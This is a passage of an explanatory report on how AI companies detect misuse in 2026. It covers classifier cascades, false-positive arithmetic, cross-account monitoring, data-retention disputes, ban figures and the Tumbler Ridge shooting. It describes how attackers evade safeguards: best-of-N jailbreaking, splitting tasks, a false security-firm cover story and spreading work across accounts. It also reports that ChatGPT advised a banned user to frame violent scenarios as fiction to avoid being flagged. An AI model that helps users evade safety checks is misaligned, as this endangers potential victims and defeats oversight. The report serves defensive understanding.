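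Broader rules seem to cause more refusals. The improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic when the researchers applied it to all four kinds of weapon. This matters for any plan to extend the method to more harms, because each new constitution brings its own false positives even if the software is free to reuse.

### A cheap check on everything and a costly check on the rest

The 2026 successor saves money by checking most traffic only lightly. Cunningham and colleagues first tried this with two text classifiers, one about a third of the size of the other. The small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10 per cent of them to the larger one. A flag from the small classifier led only to a second check, so the researchers could set a low threshold for flagging. But the small classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of the total cost because it screened everything.

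They therefore replaced it with a linear probe. In the final system, which Anthropic tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores in this formula are logits, the raw values that a model produces before it converts them into probabilities. If either the classifier or the probe strongly indicates harm, its score can therefore outweigh a mildly reassuring score from the other.

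Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works because they tend to make different mistakes. The researchers compared the scores of several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's did, and the probe and Haiku together stopped more attacks than either did alone. By itself, the probe let through only about 1.4 per cent of these attacks, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions, so it is better suited to a first check than to a final decision.

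The probe is trained on labels that apply to a whole exchange, but it has to score every token. An ordinary training method would therefore teach it to flag harmless openings that happen to come before harmful content. The researchers solved this by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not stop an answer. Without these two changes, the probe missed many more attacks.

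The paper compares four systems, all of which protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
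| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs only about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. If the separate classifiers added about 24 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add less than 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models.

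The other gains are less certain. The jailbreak rates come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks, so luck could easily explain the differences between the last three systems. The researchers also highlight a fall in refusals from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 per cent, but the earlier figure was an increase in refusals, from a different system and sample. The table gives a fairer comparison, with a fall of only 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

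If a probe takes almost no extra compute, a company could run one for each of several harms on the same activations and use its compute-heavy classifiers only on the few exchanges that a probe flags. However, the published results cover only weapons, so they do not show how well a probe would separate a security professional from an attacker.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false flags

As the earlier base-rate example showed, most flags for a rare harm are false even when the classifier is very accurate. A second check can remove many of them. Suppose that a company handles 100 million conversations. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It then sends every flagged conversation to a second classifier, which keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones. The result depends almost entirely on the base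 rate:

| | Harm in 1 of 1,000,000 conversations | Harm in 1 of 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100,000 |
| True flags, first stage | 99 | 99,000 |
| False flags, first stage | about 100,000 | about 99,900 |
| Share of flags that are true | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| True flags, second stage | about 94 | about 94,050 |
| False flags, second stage | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
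| Share of flags that are true | about 9% | about 99% |

The number of false flags is almost the same in both columns because nearly all conversations are harmless either way, so the columns differ mainly in true flags. For the more common harm, two stages make the flags highly reliable, and a company could reasonably let software take fairly strong action. For the rare harm, about ten out of eleven remaining flags are still false, so banning every flagged user would punish about 1,000 innocent people along with 94 guilty ones.

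The second stage still makes the rare harm much easier to review. Human reviewers could not read 100,000 conversations to find 99 harmful ones, but they might read about 1,100 to find 94. The second stage misses five more cases, which may be acceptable for fraud. For biological weapons, a company may prefer to block everything the first stage flags and use the second stage only to decide which cases people should examine.

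The example also makes the second stage look easier than it is. Its 1 per cent error rate has to hold for conversations that the first classifier has wrongly flagged, such as a virologist's questions about a dangerous pathogen. If the two classifiers were trained on the same examples, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second will then remove far fewer false flags. The finding that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes therefore matters as much as the accuracy of either.

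Anthropic's 2026 system has a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, so it would refuse 50,000 out of 100 million requests. If only one request in a million came from someone trying to build a weapon, at most 100 of those refusals could have stopped such a person.

### The safety margin

Some false positives come from a safety margin, a band of requests that a company deliberately blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

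A wide margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a harmful request that looks only slightly suspicious. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of behaviour, and with a wide margin that may be something the company blocked purely as a precaution. According to Anthropic, this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

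Anthropic said the technique had exposed little that was dangerous, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, a small inconvenience for a large number of programmers.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. The margin covers much of the low-risk group, which includes scans of systems that anyone can reach over the internet. It also covers some benign work. The company can widen or narrow the margin without changing what it considers harmful.

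In biology, the margin initially covered almost the whole subject. Soon after the launch, Understanding AI reported that even asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although Fable later answered the question normally. Anthropic had chosen this approach so it could release the model for other purposes while it worked on a more precise classifier. It said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

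A company can shrink the margin by raising the threshold, but the same classifier will then miss more of the harmful requests. A better classifier can reduce false positives without doing so. In August 2026, Anthropic tried to achieve this by rewriting the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

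Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not give the rate of missed requests. An 85 per cent fall in fallbacks helps users, but without that rate we cannot tell how much of the fall came from more accurate classification and how much from a narrower rule. The following month, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported another round of changes, with roughly 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session for some users.

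### What "under 5 per cent of sessions" measures

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure is not a false-positive rate because, as The Hacker News pointed out, it includes every fallback, whether or not the classifier was right. It therefore sets an upper limit on the disruption to users but does not measure how much of that disruption was a mistake.

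The figure is also a share of sessions, which can contain many requests, so one blocked request in a long session would put the whole session in the 5 per cent. It shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent of requests that the weapons classifiers refused on Sonnet 4.5, both for this reason and because the Fable classifiers cover several subjects and at first blocked nearly all of biology.

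An average also hides large differences between users. Someone who used Fable to edit essays might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist in June 2026 could have seen one in almost every session. Separate rates for biologists, security professionals and everyone else would be much more informative.

It is not obvious which of these fallbacks are mistakes. Some stop an attacker. Others affect a vaccine researcher whose request is dual-use, so the classifier has followed its rule correctly even though the user means no harm. Others fall within the safety margin, where Anthropic blocks requests it expects to be harmless, such as a student's question about proteins. The last two kinds feel the same to the user but need different remedies. A more precise classifier can help the student, while the vaccine researcher needs verified access.

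## Monitoring across many requests and accounts

The classifiers described so far judge one exchange, or at most one conversation. Some misuse shows up only when a company compares many conversations, so companies also run slower monitoring on stored records. This monitoring rarely stops a particular answer, but it can expose a whole operation. It requires companies to keep records of what customers write, which many business customers do not want.

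### What a single check misses

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. A classifier that assesses each attempt separately ignores the earlier refusals, but anyone looking at the whole account would see hundreds of refusals of nearly the same question.

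Attackers can also split a job into innocent-looking steps. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they resemble preparation for a break-in.

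Finally, a group can divide its work among several accounts or use someone else's. Requests sent with a company's stolen access key look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security pointed out, so the provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed.

Cyberattacks, fraud and influence campaigns usually take many requests, so monitoring can detect patterns across them. Monitoring helps less with child sexual abuse images and biological weapons, where a single success can cause harm before any pattern forms.

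### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each intrusion.

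The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm running defensive tests, and by giving Claude small technical tasks without explaining their purpose. Scanning a network or testing a password is routine in an authorised test, so each request was plausible if Claude believed the story.

Anthropic detected the group because its activity was sustained and intense. At the peak of the activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any human operator could. Speed alone is weak evidence of misuse, because legitimate programming agents work just as fast, but Anthropic could also consider the targets and the sequence of tasks. After detecting the activity in mid-September, the company spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

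Monitoring detected the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that the false story had kept the group hidden long enough to launch its attacks. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account of the campaign, because the company did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the same group.

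Later operations have spread the work more widely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a campaign against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent that receives only one task has even less context for recognising an attack.

### Counting flags

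The simplest form of monitoring counts how often a classifier flags each account. Suppose that a classifier flags an ordinary user in 1 per cent of conversations and an attacker in 20 per cent, and that each flag is independent of the others. The company investigates any account with at least four flags in 30 conversations. If p is the chance of a flag in one conversation, the chance of reaching four is:

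1 − [(1−p)³⁰ + 30p(1−p)²⁹ + 435p²(1−p)²⁸ + 4,060p³(1−p)²⁷]

The terms in the square brackets are the chances of exactly zero, one, two and three flags. The formula gives about 88 per cent for an attacker and 0.02 per cent for an ordinary user. The table shows how the result changes with the rule and the attacker's tactics.

| Situation | Attackers caught | Ordinary users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 99.9% | 26% |
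| Four flags needed | 88% | 0.02% |
| Four flags needed; attacker uses ten unlinked accounts, with three conversations each | 0% | 0.02% |
| The same ten accounts, which the company links into two groups of five | 58% | 0.02% |
| Four flags needed; attacker uses one account but has only ten conversations in each of three 30-day periods, which the company checks separately | 32% | 0.02% |

Ten unlinked accounts defeat the rule completely, because no account has enough conversations to collect four flags. Even incomplete linking restores much of the protection. The last row shows that a patient attacker can wait for old flags to expire, so it matters how long a company keeps its records.

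The example makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because real flags are not independent and some harmless people are flagged constantly. A million users might include 100 attackers and 1,000 security professionals whose work also triggers the classifier 20 per cent of the time. The rule would catch about 88 attackers, 877 professionals and 222 other users, so only about 7 per cent of the accounts it picked out would belong to attackers. Counting flags removes random mistakes, but it cannot separate attackers from professionals who ask for the same things.

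A fixed count of flags also fails for large customers. A firm with 3,000 conversations would collect about 30 flags by chance, so the AI company has to compare the firm's flags with the number expected for that much traffic.

Counting flags requires very little stored data. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention, so it can count their flags without keeping their prompts. But counting fails when no single conversation looks suspicious enough to flag, as with many of the small tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign. Software has to compare what people wrote to detect this kind of misuse.

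### Grouping conversations by topic

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe it in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. A Claude model extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and writes a short summary that leaves out personal details.
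2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a description, again without personal details. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another check looks for private information that has slipped through.
4. Claude arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "programming" and move down to narrower subjects.

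To test this, the researchers ran Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

Clio can reveal uses that nobody expected because it was not aimed at any one harm, whereas a classifier looks for something its developers have already described. Clio soon found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for manipulating search engines. Anthropic removed the network because the overall pattern broke its rules, although no single conversation did. Anthropic also used Clio to look for political misuse before the 2024 US election, and to find subjects on which its classifiers flagged too much or too little. For example, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs.

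The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also limits what Clio can find. Hundreds of spam accounts form a visible group, while one person who asks about a pathogen is either placed in a larger group about microbiology or left out because their group is too small. Clio is therefore much better suited to finding fraud and influence operations than rare biological misuse.

### Summaries of summaries

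Hierarchical summarisation starts from the same idea but keeps the link to the account. Sumers and colleagues introduced it in *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025), after Anthropic had enabled Claude to operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The developers could not list every harmful use of this ability. Some of the harms they did expect, such as click farms that generate fake visits to advertisements, consist of individually harmless actions.

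In the first of two main stages, a model summarises each interaction, for instance as "opened a web page and clicked on an advertisement". In the second, a model is prompted with many of these summaries together to assess what the user is doing overall and whether it might break the rules. One click on an advertisement is not suspicious, but 4,000 similar summaries from one account suggest a click farm. People review the most worrying cases, and can start with the overall summary instead of thousands of screenshots.

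Summarising makes the volume manageable but loses detail. If the first model writes "helped with a server configuration" and leaves out that the server belonged to a foreign ministry, the second model cannot recover that fact. Companies therefore have to tell the first model what to look for, so the method is somewhat less able than it first appears to find misuse they did not anticipate.

Anthropic soon used both methods for much more than their original purposes. In its March 2025 threat report, it credited Clio and hierarchical summarisation with helping to investigate a commercial influence operation that ran more than 100 fake political personas. The same report covered attempts to break into internet-connected cameras, a recruitment scam and a novice who was developing malware. The method also worked on another kind of harm in the case of the Moscow procurement manager. Once the software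 can summarise an account, adapting it to a new harm mostly requires changing its instructions.

### Linking accounts

A company has to discover that the ten accounts in the worked example belong together before it can deal with them. The obvious evidence is shared payment cards, network addresses, devices and sign-up details. Conversations can also link accounts, for example when their prompts are nearly identical or when one account continues a task that another left unfinished. Software can link accounts that share enough evidence, then apply its counts and summaries to each linked group as if it were one user.

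Weak evidence can link accounts that belong to unrelated people. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and two strangers may copy the same prompt from a website. If a company bans every account in a linked group, one mistaken link can get an innocent person banned. A shared payment card should therefore count as much stronger evidence than a shared network address.

The relays described earlier create the opposite problem, because one account may carry requests from many unrelated people. Investigators then have to use subject and style to work out which requests came from the same person. Online services developed account linking largely to fight spam and fraud, but it has also helped Anthropic expose virus research and the copying of Claude's abilities.

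### Anthropic's 30-day rule

All these methods except flag counting need stored conversations. This requirement changed nothing for most users in 2026, because companies already kept users' conversations for a time. OpenAI, for example, keeps monitoring logs from developers for up to 30 days by default. The dispute concerned businesses with zero data retention.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring these businesses to accept 30-day retention of prompts and answers to use its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applies on every platform where the models are available, and it extends to later models of similar ability. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Weaker Claude models are exempt.

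By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in cases such as an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

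Anthropic's reason for keeping records was that software cannot connect requests it has already discarded. This supports keeping them for some time, but Help Net Security noted that the company never explained why 30 days was the right period.

### Why customers objected

Many businesses accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its customers, change contracts and satisfy internal storage rules. Some firms must also restrict who reads certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, which their own staff are cleared to read but Anthropic's reviewers are not.

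The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to do its verified testing of Fable 5 because Anthropic would then hold the foundation's secret questions. Anthropic had written in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

People other than the provider may also seek access to stored data. In 2025 the court in *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. A promise not to read stored conversations would not have given those customers the same protection.

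### Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing as a way to avoid the conflict. The software looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. The customer either stores the conversations on its own infrastructure or has OpenAI store them in encrypted form, with keys the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to penalise the account. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

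Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported that customers must still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but now do so in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as a retreat under pressure from customers, which is true only of where the data is stored.

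EFS moves each conversation to the customer's storage and promptly deletes the temporary copies. Anthropic's software scans the stored data from time to time for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. If it finds any, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

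In September, Anthropic stressed that flags would go directly to the customer. By the November launch, it was clear that Anthropic also gets an alert, although it cannot open the conversations that triggered the alert.

| Arrangement | Who stores the data | Who holds the keys | Who sees a flag | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The provider by default; eligible customers can use their own | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read the conversation | Anthropic |
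| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Customer | Customer gets a Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert without the text | Customer investigates and reports back |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Customer | Customer controls the storage | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets category and severity | OpenAI decides on penalties; customer can investigate and appeal |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Customer | As above | As above |

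The two new systems share most of their design but handle a flag differently. OpenAI may have to penalise a customer based on a label that its staff cannot check. As the base-rate examples showed, most flags for a rare harm are false, so this could lead to unfair penalties unless customers are willing to reveal their conversations. Anthropic relies more on the customer to find out what happened, which works well when the cause is a rogue employee, a stolen key or an agent that exceeded its instructions, but badly when the people who receive the report are the ones misusing the model.

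Separate storage may also make it harder to link accounts. An attacker who steals keys from ten companies spreads the evidence across ten places, each with its own encryption key. The provider can still compare the alerts, but it can't compare the conversations themselves as it could under the original 30-day rule.

### What was available by December 2026

EFS entered public beta on 23 November for eligible customers on Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform on Amazon Web Services, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays within the provider's environment.

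According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the beta covers requests sent through the Messages API, the main interface for developers. It does not automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch job results and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The customer's staff cannot read the stored safety records directly because the system keeps them in a protected format. To investigate a flagged conversation, they presumably have to match its identifier with their own records.

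The 30-day rule remained the default for everyone else, with one exception. Since September, Anthropic had let selected customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications until they could move to EFS. Classifiers still checked each of these customers' requests, but Anthropic gave up the stored records it had described in August as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The risk was limited because Anthropic could choose which customers to trust and withdraw the arrangement after misuse. Even so, the exception suggests that commercial pressure influenced how strictly Anthropic applied its rule.

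OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and publish a technical white paper. By late November, its developer documentation listed both versions as arrangements for approved customers and referred customers to the white paper for details. OpenAI had renamed the version with its own storage "Private Retention". It can require particular customers to accept Private Retention for certain models after giving them written notice.

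OpenAI also reserves a stronger power, Safety Retention, to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand. It may then keep the conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. Anthropic also makes zero data retention conditional, but it applies the conditions to whole models rather than individual customers. OpenAI's two arrangements for private processing also exclude images that it suspects of being CSAM, which it keeps for manual review.

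### Whether software can scan data the company cannot read

The main criticism of both systems is that software has to decrypt a conversation before checking it for misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that a company's systems may be able to read data that its employees cannot. The customer's key protects the data from someone who steals the storage disk, but the customer has to let the provider's software use that key. Encryption alone would not stop the provider from changing the software to copy out more than a category and a severity.

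As of early September, according to the same article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or explained exactly which behaviour would trigger a flag. Customers therefore had to trust the companies on both points.

Both companies answer that only automated systems read the content. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, described EFS as monitoring by automated systems that the company provides to its customers. Customers also control access and keep audit logs, and some can have their cloud provider, rather than Anthropic, run the software. These measures make secret access harder to gain and easier to discover, but they do not show customers what the scanning software does with the conversations it opens.

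OpenAI's engineers are working on a more technical solution. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the processor, so even the machine's operator cannot read the program's memory. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running. A customer could then release its encryption key only to a version of the scanning software that an independent expert had inspected.

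This would be a much stronger guarantee than a promise about staff access, but somebody still has to inspect the program and check each new version. Frequent updates are hard to avoid because attackers change their methods. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and incident handling. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing. Metz reported in November that this was still at the alpha stage.

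*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible because security products have long worked from signals derived from data. He thinks the difficulty is in verifying it. He also points out that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, so the customer who keeps the records must also investigate them. A large bank already has a security team that can do this, but a small firm may have nobody qualified to read a Safety Case it receives.

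## Human review, account bans and reports to outside bodies

Software makes many of the decisions about what a flag means, whether the provider or the customer stores the records. But a company needs people for the hard decisions, especially whether to report a user to the police.

### From a flag to a decision

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources of cases, the company's own detection systems and user reports. Reviewers then have to triage the cases, or sort them by urgency. They should consider how severe the harm would be and how much time there is to prevent it, as well as how likely the flag is to be correct. A conversation with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a shooting this week should come before one that is almost certainly spam.

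As described earlier, only a few approved reviewers at Anthropic can read a flagged conversation, and none can if the customer stores it.

OpenAI's reviewers decide whether an account flagged for a possible threat broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). A reviewer can settle the policy question by comparing the conversation with the rule. Deciding on a referral also requires predicting what the user will do offline, which is a different skill. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

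The mildest penalty is a warning. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the whole account. A firm that runs a chatbot for thousands of people could therefore get a warning because of what a few of them typed. Anthropic can also disable a single feature, such as the computer-use tool, to stop a spammer's automation without ending all access.

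Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its Usage Policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for signing up from a country where it does not offer Claude. Banned users can still log in to appeal, delete their account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review.

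### Investigating a whole operation

Ordinary review usually starts with a flag and ends with a decision about one account. Threat-intelligence investigators try to find out who is behind an operation and how it works, and they look for cases the classifiers missed. Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with typical use, check their own data against industry reports and public code, and watch the forums and messaging platforms where attackers meet. If someone on a hacker forum advertises a new jailbreak, for example, the investigators can search for accounts that use it.

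They then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, attribute the activity to a person or group. Next they ban the accounts involved. An early ban limits the damage, but it also warns the operator and may prevent investigators from gathering more evidence. Anthropic chose early bans in the GTG-1002 espionage case.

The company uses the findings to update its shared safeguards. Engineers can add the attacker's methods to a classifier's training examples, policy staff can clarify a rule that the attacker exploited, and product staff can change how sign-up or a particular tool works. Real cases are valuable because most training examples are synthetic and may not resemble what attackers write. But this process mainly improves defences against misuse that the company has already found.

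### What the ban figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The table also includes earlier totals from its February and August 2025 reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
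| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The latest total averages about 63,000 bans a day. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each, Anthropic would need more than 650 people working eight hours every day. Software therefore almost certainly makes most of these decisions, and people see only a small share of them.

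Anthropic publishes a single total for all bans. Its only separate figures are for child abuse, and they count reports to NCMEC. As a rough comparison, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If those were all its cyber bans, they made up far less than one in a thousand of the total. Most bans must have had other grounds, which may include spam, fake accounts and sign-ups from unsupported countries.

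The jump in 2026 is therefore hard to interpret. It could reflect more misuse, better detection or a few operators who created accounts in bulk. Someone who automatically opens 10,000 accounts can raise the total 10,000 times as much as a person who asks for help with a nerve agent from one account.

Successful appeals are some evidence of mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3 per cent of appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11 per cent. Bans seem to have become less accurate as their number grew, although Anthropic may also have become more lenient on appeals. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans. Wrongly banned users are probably more likely to appeal than spammers, but many may open an account elsewhere instead.

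None of these figures shows how much misuse went undetected. A company could estimate this by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this works only for common harms. If one in a thousand of those conversations involves fraud, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten cases. If one in a million involves a biological weapon, the same sample has a 1 per cent chance of containing any, so finding none would be almost no evidence that there were none.

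### Where a report can go

A ban protects only the company's own service. To stop a shooting or warn the victim of a break-in, the company has to tell someone outside. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM, but they treat other reports as discretionary.

| Recipient | Threshold | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Police, for threats of violence | OpenAI: an imminent and credible risk, now applied more flexibly | OpenAI promises to pass on information quickly but sets no deadline |
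| Victims and security agencies, for cyberattacks | Anthropic: "when relevant" | In the GTG-1002 case, during a ten-day investigation |
| Government contacts, for biological misuse | Anthropic: the same general standard | No stated deadline |
| Other AI companies, for shared patterns | Anthropic: the same general standard, for partners and the public | The public report on GTG-1002 came about two months after detection |

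Anthropic's standard is to share findings with governments, threat-intelligence partners and the public "when relevant". This leaves nearly everything to the company's judgement, and an outsider could not use the standard to show that Anthropic should have reported a particular case.

The thresholds ought to differ because false alarms do very different amounts of harm. A company mistakenly warned of a break-in may lose a day checking its servers, while a person mistakenly reported as a future killer may find armed police at the door. This supports requiring much less evidence to warn a cyber victim than to report a potential killer. In biology, a government may know things about a laboratory or a buyer that the AI company does not, which is a reason to consult it before the evidence is complete.

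Anthropic may also disclose information because an authority asks for it. In the United States, an agency can ask the company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but this alone does not oblige it to disclose anything. Such requests help police only once they know whom to investigate, so the requests cannot replace a warning from the company.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

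OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack without informing the police. Its automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), the company's leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold for a referral.

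She then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

OpenAI's main reason for not referring the first account was that its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It also cited the privacy of its other users. Seek Your Sounds reported a further reason, that OpenAI avoids excessive enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing.

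*Mother Jones* later published details that make the decision look harder to defend. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous real shopping mall. A specific target is evidence of planning, though it does not show that an attack was near. The magazine also reported that, on the second account, ChatGPT had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. If so, the model helped a banned user get past the company's other safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article.

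OpenAI also drew criticism for how it dealt with the authorities after the attack. The provincial government said that OpenAI attended a previously arranged meeting with its officials the next day and did not mention the account. A day later, OpenAI asked for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

### What OpenAI changed

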